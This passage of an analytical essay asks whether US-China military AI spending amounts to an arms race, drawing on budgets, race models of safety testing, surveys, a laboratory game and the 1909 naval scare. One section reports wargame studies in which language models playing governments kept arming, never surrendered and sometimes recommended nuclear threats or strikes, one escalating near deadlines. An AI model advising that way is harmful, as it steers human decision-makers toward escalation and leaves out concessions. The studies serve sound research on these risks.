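The 2027 request is evidence against his argument about size and speed. Drones and counter-drone systems would make up about 5 per cent of the $1.45 trillion that the Pentagon requested, up from under 2 per cent of its budget the year before. Their funding would at least triple in a year, which few peacetime programmes have done, while the whole budget would grow by 44 per cent.

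But the United States has only requested this money. If reconciliation fails and Congress provides the other $20.6 billion in full, drone funding will be about a quarter higher than the $16.5 billion requested for 2026. With the Senate's extra $5 billion for DAWG and the counter-drone task force, it would be just over half higher. But if last year's figure was the $25 billion that "tripling" implies, funding would fall by about a sixth without the Senate's addition and stay roughly flat with it. Whether American drone spending is growing quickly therefore depends on which figure for last year is correct.

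The answer also depends on what counts as military AI. Drones are easier to count than AI, but many drones need little AI. The narrowest item, $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, is 0.3 per cent of the total request. That share would fit Scharre's view quite well even if Congress approved the full $4.5 billion. Adding the $46 billion for AI infrastructure makes the sum about eleven times as large, but computing centres could be used for accounting as well as weapons design.

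An arms race also has to last longer than a one-year surge in spending, and the American increase may not. Hurst called the request a "generational investment" but described reconciliation as suited to one-time increases, and Breaking Defense suggested that 2027 could be a single surge. Nobody outside China can measure how fast its military AI spending is growing, so nobody can test whether the two sides are responding to each other. The evidence supports calling the American request an attempt at a very rapid build-up, but calling the whole rivalry an arms race in military AI requires facts about China that are not public.

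### What would count as proof of matching

A convincing case that one state is matching another would need more than a single budget. It would need several kinds of evidence that point to matching and that other explanations, such as lessons from Ukraine or pressure from industry, would not predict.

| Evidence | What matching China would predict | The public record |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | American plans change after officials learn of new Chinese plans | Trump chose the total in January 2026, and officials cited Ukraine in April |
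| Size | Larger Chinese increases lead to larger American ones | No reliable Chinese series |
| Type of weapon | Purchases suit a war in the western Pacific | A mixture, with over a quarter for counter-drone systems that are useful almost anywhere |
| Slowdown | American spending slows when Chinese spending does | No known Chinese slowdown |
| Internal papers | Officials calculate requests from estimates of Chinese forces | Replicator's timetable came from the budget calendar |

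The most direct evidence of matching would be an internal planning document that used an estimate of China's drones to calculate how many the United States should buy. Such a document would be hard to explain any other way. A slowdown in American spending after one particular rival cut back would also be useful evidence, because only matching predicts it. Spending increases are less informative, because nearly every explanation predicts them when threats are growing.

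The failure of the reconciliation bill could provide a partial test in the other direction. Congress seems likely to refuse most of the drone money because of debt, elections and disputes over procedure, which have little to do with China. If Chinese planners respond to what the United States buys, their purchases should grow more slowly over the next few years than they otherwise would have. But if they respond to American ambitions, the request may already have alarmed them, and the refusal may come too late to change their plans. Procurement notices might show a large slowdown, if the PLA keeps publishing them.

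## Mathematical models of speed and safety testing

Budgets show how much a state buys, but not how long it tests those purchases. A programme whose budget doubles could hire more testers or skip tests to get more drones into service. Economists and political scientists have modelled this kind of choice, mostly for companies or states racing to build very advanced AI. The simplest model has one buyer and no rival.

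### When one buyer should stop testing

In a simple model, an army has a finished drone design and must decide how many months to test it. Each month of delay causes a loss of *L*, because the army has to do without the drone. A fault that remains when the drone enters service causes a loss of *H*. The chance that one remains after *t* months is e^(−*rt*), where *r* measures how quickly testers find faults. At *r* = 0.1, that chance is 37 per cent after 10 months and 14 per cent after 20.

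Expected cost = *L* × *t* + *H* × e^(−*rt*)

More testing pays as long as each extra month lowers the expected cost of a fault by more than *L*. It stops paying at

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*rH*/*L*)

With *H* = 100, *r* = 0.1 and *L* = 2, the army should test for 16 months and accept a 20 per cent chance of a fault. If a rival's progress convinces officials that delay is twice as harmful, the best time falls to 9 months and the chance of a fault rises to 40 per cent. If a better simulator then lets testers find faults twice as fast, the best time falls to 8 months and the chance of a fault returns to 20 per cent. In this illustration, hurry shortens testing, but the 8-month programme is as safe as the 16-month one because testers find faults faster.

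Software engineers have long used similar calculations. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) credits Dalal and Mallows with posing the problem in 1988 as a trade-off between the cost of testing and the expected loss from remaining faults. Goel and Okumoto's version, described in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), has two extreme cases. The best choice is not to test at all if delay is expensive enough, which in the example happens once *L* reaches 10, and not to use the system if fixing faults after release costs far more than the system is worth.

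The exponential curve depends on strong assumptions. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) uses Goel and Okumoto's model, in which testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number left and engineers start fixing each one immediately. Learned software fits these assumptions poorly, because retraining can add new faults and tests can leave out some conditions entirely. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that the test range can never reveal, the best testing time hardly changes, at 15 months, but the chance that a fault remains when testing ends rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

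*L*, the harm from delay, is mostly the chance of war in a given month multiplied by the loss from fighting without the drone. *H* also depends on the chance of war, since many hidden faults do little harm in peacetime. If a rival makes war twice as likely in every year of the drone's service, *L* and *H* both double, their ratio stays the same, and the army should still test for 16 months. A rival's build-up therefore justifies less testing only if the danger is concentrated in the next few years. Officials who want to shorten tests need evidence of that timing, not just evidence that the rival is dangerous.

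### *Racing to the Precipice*

In the buyer's formula, a rival can change the costs *L* and *H* but makes no choices of its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and choose their precautions in response to each other. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *m* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

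The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *m*, the weight of capability, is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

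Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*m*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. With *n* teams, the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut adds a 0.01 chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *m*/(*ne*). Since safety cannot exceed 1, every team chooses the smaller of 1 and *m*/(*ne*).

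With two teams, *e* = 1 and *m* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If hostility (*e*) falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for four races.

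| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *m* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *m* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *m* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *m* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In all four races, disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak knows that it will probably lose unless it cuts precautions. In the first race, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25. A strong team that learns it is strong can't offset a weak team's cuts, because its own safety level was already at the maximum.

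When all teams have full information, the danger comes from close races, because the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. If the lead is 0.3 and hostility is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could draw level by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, but winning would then be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its safety level to win. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2.

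This complicates the case for openness between rivals. American officials often describe Chinese AI models as only a few months behind, and the mathematical model predicts the most corner-cutting when hostile rivals are close and can see each other's progress. But it doesn't include agreements, so it leaves out the benefit of being able to check whether a rival is keeping one. An inspection could reassure each side that the other is holding back, but also reveal how close the other is.

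### Luck, laggards and safety gains

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the competitor with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also plays a part. The more "decisive" the race, the more a lead in performance matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65 per cent at 6 and 99 per cent at 50. When luck matters more than a small lead, a state gains little by cutting precautions, so less decisive races are usually safer.

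Luck also changes the result about information. In one example, with hostility at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, two states that know they are close have less reason to cut corners on safety, because a tiny lead no longer determines the winner. States that know only their own capability become careful more slowly as decisiveness falls, since a weak state may still take risks in the hope of beating a rival whose capability it doesn't know.

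A slightly better drone seldom wins a war, so decisiveness is probably low for most military AI, and openness about capabilities is then preferable under the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, when American officials greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal. However, their evidence is the number of missiles the United States built, which doesn't show that the Americans tested them less.

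*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option of waiting until a state understands a technology better. In each period of the model, each of two states can wait, use a modest version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

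The state that is behind takes big risks only if it is hostile enough to care who wins and close enough to have a chance. Otherwise, it waits. Matching its rival therefore lowers the shared risk if the state was desperate and fairly capable, because it becomes more cautious. If the state had been waiting, matching gives it a reason to start taking big risks, and the shared risk rises.

In the same model, safety research can make a disaster more likely. In an example with hostility at 0.3, neither state uses the most powerful version if each attempt has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but both always use it if the chance is below about 17 per cent. Research that lowers the chance from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore raise the overall risk, because both states start using a version they had avoided. Further improvements then reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues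 get this result even when the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour the model allows.

A better test simulator would never leave the lone buyer from the start of this section worse off. If testers found faults twice as fast and the cost of delay stayed at 2, the army would cut testing from 16 months to 11.5 and still halve the chance of a fault, to 10 per cent. With a rival, a state that cuts testing also puts pressure on the other to do the same, and the two reactions together can more than cancel the gain.

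### Models from 2025 and 2026

David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a larger disaster may not make states more cautious. Suppose that being first is worth 10 if no disaster follows, and that whoever goes first has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does *D* worth of harm to each side. A state that goes first expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × *D*. If it waits and its rival goes first, it expects −0.2 × *D*. Going first is better by 8, whether *D* is 10 or 10,000, because the state faces the same risk of disaster either way.

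A penalty that falls only on the state causing the disaster does not cancel out like this. In the example, a penalty of 40 would remove the advantage of going first, since 0.2 × 40 is 8. David Tan wrote mainly about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental task a person can, but he lists autonomous weapons among the technologies that may have the same structure.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite conclusion. In their model, two states choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. For example, if a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs 10, even a state certain to win the race would expect a loss of 0.65 (0.85 − 1.5).

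The two models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. David Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will go ahead anyway, so holding back prevents nothing. Roussel and colleagues let the rival pause too, so a state that holds back can lower the risk. They also find cases in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys about superintelligence and can't be applied to drones, but the disagreement about restraint is relevant to them. An official who thinks China will field undertested weapons whatever the United States does should ask which harms American restraint would still prevent.

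Military rivalry rarely has a final winner, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops the assumption that it does. They model two firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

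Suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and that racing together would raise each firm's profits by 4 per cent a year. Slowing to the pace of safety gives up half of that growth, so both firms are better off holding back if racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster above 2 per cent. Each might still gain at the other's expense by breaking away, so their shared interest in holding back doesn't guarantee that they will. In the full model, firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome can be stable when the risk is in between.

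Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier in this model, partly because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. This is more encouraging than the result from Stafford and colleagues, although even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is easier when firms are patient and harder when capabilities are hidden, much as in the repeated games described earlier. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because capabilities already ahead of safety stay dangerous until safety catches up. An army that stops buying an undertested drone likewise still has the ones already delivered.

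Competition can also make developers too slow to release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it for another period. A strong advantage to being first pushes them to release too early. But if their systems are similar, both firms learn from one firm's release whether the technology is safe, so each may wait for the other to take the risk. Armies can similarly watch how drones perform in other countries' wars before choosing their own, at least when the designs are similar enough to share faults.

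*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total is split among more firms, they spend a larger share of it on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the number of firms.

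### How well the models fit weapons

Most of these models have a single prize, but armies buy hundreds of systems over decades, and getting one six months late seldom decides a war. A few capabilities may come closer to a single prize, such as a reliable way to find all of a rival's nuclear missiles. Being first with an ordinary drone gives a smaller and shorter advantage, so the models probably overstate the temptation to cut tests.

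Officials' beliefs can matter more than the facts, though. A president who says that "whoever wins SI wins" may act as if there were a single prize, and his officials may cut corners on safety testing as a result. The models could then predict behaviour fairly well even if they describe the weapons inaccurately.

The assumption of a shared disaster fits even less well, because an unreliable weapon usually harms its user first. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misidentified targets, friendly fire and worse performance in combat than in exercises among the failures of poorly validated systems. If a drone misses an enemy radar, the pilots flying behind it may be shot down. Such a loss works like the private penalty in David Tan's model. The army can avoid it by testing, whatever its rival does, so it does not cancel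 out.

Some race models assume that the careless side bears the harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip precautions move faster but bear the risk themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover a product is unsafe, in which case nobody adopts it and its maker gets nothing. Troops can similarly decline to use a drone they don't trust.

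*Racing to the Precipice* also subtracts safety from performance, but a weapon's reliability is part of its performance. If only 60 per cent of an army's drones work, 1,000 of them do the job of 600, so a state that rushed to match its rival's numbers would still have a weaker force, and testing would help it compete.

An army can offset some failures by buying more units. If 20 per cent of its drones fail at random, it can order 1,250 to have about 1,000 that work, which may be cheaper than another year of tests. This is a sensible argument for testing cheap drones less than expensive ones. It doesn't hold if every drone runs the same faulty software, because a decoy that fools one may fool all 1,250. Nor does it apply to friendly fire, which extra drones would only increase.

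### Harm that the buyer does not count

An army's own incentive to test its AI systems comes only from the harms its decision-makers care about. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) claims that Israel's armed forces used undertested AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza, despite evidence that such systems were inaccurate. If so, civilians in Gaza were most at risk from a wrong recommendation, while the software's users were much safer. Faults can also harm allies fighting nearby. A mistaken attack on a rival's forces could start a war that neither side wanted, which is closer to the shared disaster in the race models.

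An official may also leave out harm from faults that appear only under a successor. Suppose that 60 of the 100 units of harm in the original example fall on the army's own forces and 40 on civilians and allies, and that half of the harm to the army's own forces would appear only after the official has left. The table applies the testing formula to the harm each decision-maker counts, still assuming that an untested drone certainly has a fault.

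| What the decision-maker counts | *H* | *L* | Months of testing | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harm | 100 | 2 | 16 | 20% |
| Harm to own forces | 60 | 2 | 11 | 33% |
| Harm to own forces while in office | 30 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| The same, with delay costing twice as much | 30 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is extreme because the effects multiply. Doubling the cost of delay cuts testing from 16 months to nine for an official who counts all the harm, but it leads the official in the last row to skip testing altogether. Fear of a rival is therefore most dangerous where officials already ignore much of the harm. How much they ignore may explain more about which tests get cut than the size of the rival's lead.

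The official in the table is more selfish than most. Many officials care about what happens to soldiers and civilians after they themselves leave office, and officers often serve for decades, long enough for a bad weapon to damage their careers. But an official can take credit for a fast delivery immediately, which adds a personal reason to avoid delay.

Combat can also affect safety in either direction. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that smaller wars prove AI weapons in combat instead of on test ranges and shorten every rival's planning horizon. Combat gives faster feedback, which raises *r* and can make a short test safe. A shorter horizon lowers the *H* that officials count, so they also cut testing, but the weapon is then more likely to be faulty. An outside observer would see the same shorter schedule in both cases.

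For companies, economists often suggest liability as a remedy. In a single-firm version of their model, Choi and colleagues find that the firm releases its system at the right time if its share of the harm matches its share of the benefits. Courts seldom make armies pay for harm done in combat, so liability is a weak remedy for military AI. An independent test office with the power to hold a weapon back can partly substitute for it, because its testers have less reason to ignore faults that would appear later or hurt someone else.

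## Surveys, laboratory games and simulated crises

Researchers can use experiments to isolate the effect of a rival's build-up from everything else that happened in the same year, which they cannot do with budget records. They randomly assign people to two groups, tell only one group that a rival is building a weapon, ask both the same question, and compare the answers. If the difference is too large to be chance, they can attribute it to the news about the rival. These experiments can show that a rival's move changes people's choices, other things being equal, but not what a defence ministry would do. Respondents answer alone and within minutes, while a ministry has to negotiate budgets, consult lawyers and book test ranges.

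### Public support when a rival has the weapon

The Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, appeals to the "public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have used it to argue that public revulsion is a legal reason to oppose them. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 to find out whether they felt this revulsion. *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), her later account of the survey, reports that a majority opposed the weapons and that people who were unsure leaned towards caution.

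Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked a version of an earlier researcher's question but varied the context. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Support for using them rose when they would protect American troops. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology. That claim is too strong, because average support can rise substantially while many people remain opposed.

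Sample size limits what such an experiment can detect. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 6 percentage points between the groups. A study of that size would detect a shift of 15 points but could miss a shift of 4 points.

Carpenter disputed whether Horowitz's design measured the public conscience at all. The design also presents the rival's programme as a fact, whereas voters usually hear about it from a minister who wants money, and they may not believe the minister. One sentence in a questionnaire could therefore have more effect than one speech, though it could also have less effect than years of speeches.

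Support also depends on how the question is worded. The Colgate Maroon-News reports that Horowitz found more support for deployment when the question was about costs and benefits instead of morality, even among people told that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. Mentioning a rival may also raise support partly by turning a moral question into a strategic one.

A later survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested Americans' concerns about accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. A government that skipped tests to catch up with a rival might therefore gain support for the purchase but lose it after the first accident. However, both experiments measured support for the weapons rather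 than willingness to test them less.

There is little evidence on whether soldiers respond differently from civilians. In the 2013 survey, Carpenter found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. Active-duty troops make up only about half a per cent of American adults, so an ordinary national sample of 1,000 would include about five. The survey also didn't mention a rival, so it doesn't show whether news of one would sway soldiers more or less than civilians.

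### Nine countries in 2026

In a much larger survey from January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Taiwan and Finland, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The survey didn't test the effect of a rival's programme. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that people in every country gave the lowest rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. A system used for attack might well have scored lower.

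The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. The predicted rating was 2.7 points higher at the highest score for that belief than at the lowest, compared with a difference of about 1 point for hawkish views on military force. Trust in China to behave responsibly had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but the largest possible difference in trust corresponded to a difference of only about 0.3 points in the predicted rating.

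These figures suggest that fear of a particular rival explains little of the variation in public support. However, a person can distrust China without knowing anything about its drones, or trust it and still want to keep up with it.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite before the survey. They suggest that the security dilemma may explain the result, since a dangerous technology can seem necessary if rivals will have it anyway. They also suggest that some people simply consider AI important, in both its benefits and its harms. The survey can't show which explanation is right because all respondents answered the same questions, and only once. Telling half the respondents that a rival had stopped its programme would be a better test.

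### A race for money

Surveys record what people say they would support, whereas careless choices in a laboratory game can cost players money. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and analysed the choices of 338. The players were members of the public acting as rival companies, and the researchers did not set out to recruit officials or soldiers.

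Each pair played as follows:

1. Both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.
2. They earn 1 point each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. Each sees the other's choice, position and accumulated risk before the next round.
4. The game has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later one.
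5. The player in front at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 each.
6. A winner or tied player may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback is the share of that player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Suppose a game ends after five rounds, and one player chooses Unsafe in the first round and Safe in the other four. If the rival always chooses Safe, the first player wins by half a step and holds 106.4 points. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, one Unsafe choice in five rounds carries a 12 per cent chance of a setback, which lowers the player's expected score to 93.6 points. The rival gets 4.6. But if the rival responds with Unsafe in the second round, the two tie, and each has an expected score of 49.3.

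| Choices over five rounds | Expected points, maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Both always Unsafe | 54 | 24 | 6 |
| One Unsafe choice, rival always Safe | 104.3 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Always Safe, rival makes one Unsafe choice | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| One Unsafe choice each, in different rounds | 54.9 | 49.3 | 45.9 |

The rules give players a strong reason to match a rival's risk. Even in the 90 per cent group, matching an Unsafe choice is worth about ten times as much as staying Safe, because a loser gets no prize however careful it was. Like the race models with a single prize, the game therefore probably exaggerates the pressure on most weapon programmes.

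Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful. The two groups they had planned did not differ measurably, and both chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time from the second round on. They then added the 10 per cent group, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. A player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices.

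The rival's previous move mattered more. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. But Fernández Domingos and Han examined this question only after their main predictions had failed. In the statistical model they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

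The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was barely significant and depended on controlling for players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that players who are behind take the most risks.

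Every player in the game had a rival, so the results can't show how much risk competition added. A control group could have played the same number of rounds towards a fixed target, with no opponent. The game also let players choose Unsafe without first having to convince a tester, a lawyer or a legislature.

The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, as when a faulty weapon fails the army using it. So the results don't show whether players would take more or fewer risks if the harm fell on bystanders instead.

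### Language models as rival governments

Few governments would let researchers test their cabinet on the same crisis repeatedly, so some researchers have used language models instead. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. They chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran 10 simulations per model from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

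In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, a nation gained a point of military capacity when it built up its forces and lost one when it disarmed. Capacity rose steadily with every model and from every starting point, even though disarming improved other measures, such as political stability. The researchers interpret this as a sign of an arms race. The models' written reasoning often equated more military spending with more security.

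However, eight nations arming together is only weak evidence that they were matching one another, just as two budgets rising together would be. The main simulations did not test whether the same nation would arm less if its rivals disarmed. The researchers had also given some nations the goal of changing the world order, which could lead them to arm regardless of what the others did.

The results also varied widely between models. In the neutral setting, GPT-3.5's escalation score, which gives more weight to more violent actions, rose to about two and a half times its initial level. GPT-4, from the same company, took no violent action in that setting. Results for one version of a model are therefore a poor guide to how the next will behave.

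In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline, and nine were open-ended. The table covers the 18 games between different models.

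| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly held back in open-ended games but attacked late in games with a deadline. The median of its most aggressive move per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. This resembles what the theory of repeated games predicts, that restraint collapses when both sides know the contest is about to end. But Claude's median was about 850 with or without a deadline, so GPT-5.2's change isn't evidence of a general rule.

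Payne also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the effect of other details in those scenarios. The deadlines also involved defeat in a crisis, so they differ from a delivery date for drones.

None of the models conceded or surrendered in any of the 21 games, even when losing, although the ladder had eight options for doing so. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, about 7 per cent of the time. Real governments make concessions in crises, so these games may be a poor guide to how rivals would negotiate limits on weapons.

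*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled experiment. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied which real country was making the decision. Each question was asked five times with the answer options shuffled, which produced about 380,000 responses. In crises, the share of responses recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

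Some versions of a crisis scenario added that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. The addition made three of the eight models more likely to recommend a nuclear threat or strike. Since the rest of the scenario stayed the same, this is better evidence of the effect of pressure than a comparison of different crises would be. It still doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because the added text also suggested the nuclear option.

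The models gave the same answer on all five tries for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Fairly consistent answers can still produce a figure this low, because a model that gave its usual answer 84 per cent of the time would give it on all five tries only about 42 per cent of the time. But a researcher who ran each crisis once could easily mistake a stray answer for the effect of a rival's move.

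The decision most like matching a rival's spending was whether a state should pursue its own nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues found no significant difference between any two models on that question. They had only 25 scenarios for it, compared with 76 for crises, so they could have missed smaller differences.

### Models and human experts in the same wargame

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Payne adds that the models did not properly account for differences between opponents. This is a serious weakness in a study of matching a rival's spending, because the right response depends on the rival's motives.

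Rivera and colleagues likewise note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than their models were. They suggest this may be because the models probably learned from academic writing about international relations, which concentrates on how conflicts escalate, but this explanation is still untested. Studies of older wargames also found more nuclear use when computers did more of the work. A simulation run entirely by language models may therefore overstate how readily human leaders would escalate.

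Expert players are a better stand-in for officials, but they too know that nobody will die and that their careers are safe. The crisis studies described here also mostly start after the weapons exist, when the decisions about testing are over. A useful wargame about weapons testing would have to give teams a budget, a list of untested systems and reports about a rival's progress. Researchers could then vary those reports at random and record which tests each team cancelled.

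The models' tendencies may still matter, because armed forces are starting to use such software for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. But a planner who asked a model for ways out of a crisis might get answers that include no concessions, and might not notice the omission.

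## Earlier arms races and how their weapons were tested

Historians of earlier arms races can compare what a government feared with what its rival actually had, which players in a wargame can seldom do. They can also see what happened when rushed weapons entered service. Two famous forecasts, one British and one American, had horizons of about three years, close to the one officials now use for military AI.

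### The naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, warned that Germany was building warships faster than its published schedule allowed. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts, the newest type of big-gun warship, by the spring of 1912, when Britain was due to have 18. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how reports of secret early shipbuilding raised the forecast for Germany to 17, and possibly 21.

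Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, asked for six new dreadnoughts, three times the previous year's order. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill thought four would be enough, while a public campaign demanded eight. The cabinet agreed to order four, and four more if necessary, and in July it decided to build the second four. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

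Much of the intelligence was correct. In the autumn of 1908 the German navy promised two shipyards their contracts months before the official date. Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms company Vickers who also gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, walked out on the ice off one of the yards, in Danzig, and saw that work had begun on a battleship's keel. Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy minister, admitted in March 1909 that the contracts had been promised early and said he had wanted a better price.

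The Admiralty wrongly assumed that German yards that started ships early would also finish them early. British visitors had toured impressive German shipyards and gun factories for years. A naval attaché reported in 1906 that six yards could each complete a battleship in two years, and by 1908 the head of naval intelligence thought Germany could start eight or nine a year. But large German warships took 36 to 40 months to build, partly because a monopoly supplier delivered armour late and the navy kept changing its designs. Visitors could see new workshops without learning about the late deliveries. An analyst who counts a rival's chips or drone factories today could make the same mistake.

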